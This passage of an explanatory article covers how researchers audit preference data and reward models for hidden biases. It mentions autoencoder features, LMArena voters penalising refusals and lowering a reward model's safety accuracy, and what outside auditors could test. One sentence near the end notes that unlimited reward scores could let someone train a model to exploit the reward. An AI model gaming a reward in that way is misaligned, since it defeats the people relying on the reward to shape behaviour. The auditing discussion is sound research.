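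Their autoencoder learns 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. One language model names each feature from five examples, and another checks the name on 300 further pairs. The researchers discard names that don't fit and compare the rest with explanations that some raters had written for their choices. The explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for inactive features picked at random.

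They also measured how LMArena voters' dislike of refusals, even justified ones, affects a reward model. A model trained on their votes chose the right answer to only 8.9% of safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of the votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2% with no clear loss elsewhere. But this result overstates how much harm the original votes did, because reversing a vote removes its effect and also adds the opposite effect. Deleting the votes would measure their contribution more directly.

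With only 32 features, the method describes broad patterns. Sustainability got its own feature in Community Alignment, where it distinguished the answers in 13% of pairs. A group that appears in one pair in 500 probably wouldn't get one, so an investigator who suspects a bias against that group should search for its name and compare win rates directly. Even that search can miss a preference that an AI judge passed on indirectly, as Parikh suspects happened with brands.

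Records of who rated each answer can show whether most raters share a preference. In Community Alignment, raters on average preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

### What outsiders can't check

Leading developers rarely release their reward models or preference data, so outsiders can't use most of these methods on their models. Outsiders can study openly documented models such as OLMo and Tülu, but those models have different data and rewards, so a cause found there may not explain a bias in ChatGPT or Claude.

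The most useful disclosure would be the checkpoint from just before preference training, because outsiders can't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT with the base model alone. A developer that didn't want to publish the checkpoint could let auditors send it prompts, which would be enough to test whether a bias in hiring decisions was already present. If it was, a record of which models wrote the SFT examples would help explain it.

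To test the reward model, auditors would need only a service that scores the answers they submit. They could swap names and group labels in those answers, or run RewardExplainer, without seeing the weights. Developers might reasonably limit this access, since anyone who could get unlimited scores could train a model to exploit the reward.

Preference data can contain private conversations, which is a reason not to publish all of it. A developer could still report the win rate of answers that mention each group, along with the instructions to raters and the names of any AI judges. Usually only the developer of a leading model can retrain it, so an outside auditor could specify which pairs to remove and which to remove as a control, and the developer could retrain the model each way and publish both results.
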